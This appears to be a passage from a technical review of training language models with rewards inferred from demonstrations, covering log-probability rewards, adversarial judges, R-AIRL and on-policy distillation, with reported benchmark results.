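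r̂(s, a) = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

The reward is positive for tokens that became more likely in the second half of training. In the wages problem, Li and colleagues changed 1.2 to 2.2 by hand, and the wrong digit received a low reward.

The second model also provides a reward that practice can increase. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the chance of the better one rose from 10% halfway through training to 20% at the end. Zeng and colleagues penalize the learner for departing from its starting model, π_SFT, with β setting the strength of the penalty. The best policy is then proportional to π_SFT · exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is the inferred reward. With β = 0.5, practice raises the chance of the better answer from 20% to 56%. If the second half of training had made the worse answer more likely instead, practice would amplify that change too.

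Li and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 100,000 demonstrations from the Open-Orca dataset. They then trained each model further on the same prompts. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers better than the SFT model's in 55% to 67% of comparisons on three sets of instructions. Scores rose by 0.2 to 0.5 on the ten-point MT-Bench scale. Without the halfway model, the win rates were only 40% to 51%, so the SFT model's log-probability alone was of little or no use as a reward.

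Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, subtract the original pretrained model's log-probability instead. They give the reward once, at the end of each response. After SFT on one dataset, they use PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the model on prompts from another, without any example responses.

With Mistral-7B, this raised the average score on four benchmarks from 30.0 to 32.4. Extending SFT from two passes through the data to six lowered the average to 24.2, so longer training does not explain the gain, although the additional prompts may explain part of it. With LLAMA3-8B, accuracy at following instructions rose from 28.4% to 41.5%, compared with 31.1% for a model trained using a reward model built from preference data. But LLAMA3-8B's accuracy on graduate-level questions requiring step-by-step reasoning fell from 25.7% to 18.3%. Zhang and colleagues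 warn that the reward generalises poorly if the pretrained model is weak or SFT has overfitted.

### Training a judge alongside the model

These rewards stay fixed during practice, while adversarial methods keep updating the reward, as GAIL does. Adversarial methods can also use demonstrations that contain only final answers. Cloning such demonstrations teaches a model to write the answer directly, but practice lets it develop its own reasoning before answering.

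*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses one language model as both learner and critic. The critic receives an expert's answer and the learner's answer to the same question, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The learner earns a reward when the critic picks its answer and a smaller one for a tie. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate judge, which sees one answer at a time, without the reasoning, and estimates the probability that the answer came from the reference set. That probability is the learner's reward.

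The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first two rows come from Cai and colleagues and the rest from Bou and colleagues. The last column shows reinforcement learning with a program that checks each answer. Neither inferred-reward method used this program for training.

| Task | SFT | Inferred reward | Checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining four numbers to make 24 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
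| General mathematics (DeepMath, 7B model) | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Writing code for an arithmetic puzzle | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Converting a molecule's notation to its formula | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

The multiplication result shows how much depends on the missing reasoning. The SFT model had to give the product in one go and almost never succeeded, which is a different problem from compounding errors. On the chemistry task, where Bou and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning matters less, SFT did best.

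Practice produced recovery behaviour that the demonstrations lacked. In the task of making 24, the model learned to try a combination, reject it as "too high" and go back, which the SFT model did not do.

Bou and colleagues trained their models for longer with the judge than with checked answers, so the judge's small leads in multiplication and coding do not show that it is a better reward. But a judge can have an advantage when every attempt at a problem is wrong, because a checker scores all the attempts the same, while a judge can still give a higher score to the one closest to correct.

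The reward also comes partly from the judge's pretraining. With the same demonstrations, accuracy on the coding task was 71.8% with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge and 87.8% with a 32-billion-parameter one. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, removing the direct comparison with the expert's answer lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on DeepMath from 41.3% to 36.9%, close to the 35.7% from SFT.

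Neither method needs a task with a checkable answer. GPT-5 preferred poems by Cai and colleagues' largest model to the expert's 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% after SFT. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write a medical research grant's abstract from its title. When people with biomedical training saw a real and a generated abstract side by side, they mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time. This measures how closely the generated abstracts resemble real ones, not the quality of the proposed research.

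An earlier experiment by the same team shows why they keep training the judge. With a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, the reward rose steadily while the model converged on a single theme, and 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With a judge trained alongside it, the model learned to write varied biomedical abstracts like those in the reference set.

### When matching the expert's answer counts as success

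Other demonstrations include the expert's full reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses these in a method called R-AIRL. The positive examples for its discriminator include the learner's solutions whenever their final answer matches the expert's, because a discriminator trained only to separate expert text from the learner's text could do so by style. The negative examples are the learner's other solutions and expert solutions with errors deliberately added.

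The table gives accuracy in per cent on school mathematics (GSM8K), questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) and medical questions (MedReason). The R-AIRL column shows results for the version that trains the discriminator on only the last token of each solution.

| Dataset | Model | SFT | R-AIRL | Checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
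| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL scored higher than SFT in seven of the nine settings, but only the gains on GSM8K are large. The other four gains are at most 1.7 points, and each score has a margin of error of about two points. SFT scored higher with Llama3.1-8B on the two datasets other than GSM8K.

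Training the discriminator on every token should show more precisely where the learner went wrong, but it made training less stable. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way reached only 38.4% on GSM8K, far below SFT. On MMLU-Pro, the same model's learned reward could rise without a lasting gain in accuracy. A learner that maximises an inferred reward can exploit the discriminator's mistakes, and more frequent scores give it more mistakes to exploit.

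Fanconi and colleagues describe R-AIRL as learning from demonstrations alone, but when a question has one right answer, comparing the model's answer with a correct expert's amounts to checking it. When they removed this comparison in a test with a smaller model, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 56% to 31%. They also used accuracy on separate validation questions to choose which version of each model to keep, including the SFT models. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) explicitly combines demonstrations with answer checking by multiplying a reward learned from human demonstrations by a checker's output.

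The R-AIRL reward can help find mistakes. The researchers changed one number or operator in a correct GSM8K solution and looked for the sharpest drop in the reward. With a score for every token, the sharpest drop was within one token of the change in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. But the discriminator had trained on similar changes to numbers and operators, so the test is weaker evidence that the reward can find other kinds of mistakes.

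### A teacher that corrects the learner's own text

A stronger model can also correct the learner directly. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and at each point a teacher model gives its own probabilities for the next token. The method resembles DAgger with a tireless expert. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) sets out the usual objective, which is to minimise

E_{y∼π} Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_T(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

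Here x is the prompt, y the student's answer, π the student and π_T the teacher. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when their probabilities agree and large when the student gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. In SFT on the teacher's text, by contrast, the teacher writes the text and the student learns only from the tokens the teacher chose, as *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) explains.

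The most common implementation scores only the token that the student wrote, with log π_T − log π as the reward. If the student gave the token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the reward is −3.9. The teacher therefore supplies a reward for every partial answer the student reaches, including faulty ones. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies the method to ordinary text; the student writes continuations from selected points in a training corpus. The method doesn't need a program to check answers, but it does need an existing capable teacher whose probabilities the student can access. Zhang, Gai and colleagues found that cloning may work just as well if the student can represent the teacher's policy.

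*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this training. One treats a whole answer as a reinforcement learning problem, so it accounts for a token's effect on later text. The other is "myopic" because it compares student and teacher separately at each point. *Flash-OPD* (2026) makes use of this limitation. Each score depends only on the text so far, so training can cut an answer short and keep the scores already collected.

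Even a clear correction may have little effect when the student is confident in the token it wrote. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, show that the common implementation suppresses these updates because it multiplies the reward by 1 − p, where p is the student's probability for the token. If the teacher gives that token 1%, the push on its raw score is 1.96 when p is 50%, but only 0.05 when p is 99%. Cao and colleagues instead match the student's probability directly to the teacher's, which restores much of the signal.

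The teacher may also be a poor guide when the student's text contains errors, because the teacher would not have written that text itself. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) calls this "reversed exposure bias". Its method returns to the last sound step and has the teacher continue from there, so the teacher never has to work from faulty text. The training example keeps the student's faulty steps, adds a word such as "However", and then gives the teacher's correct continuation, so the student learns to notice and correct its own mistakes.
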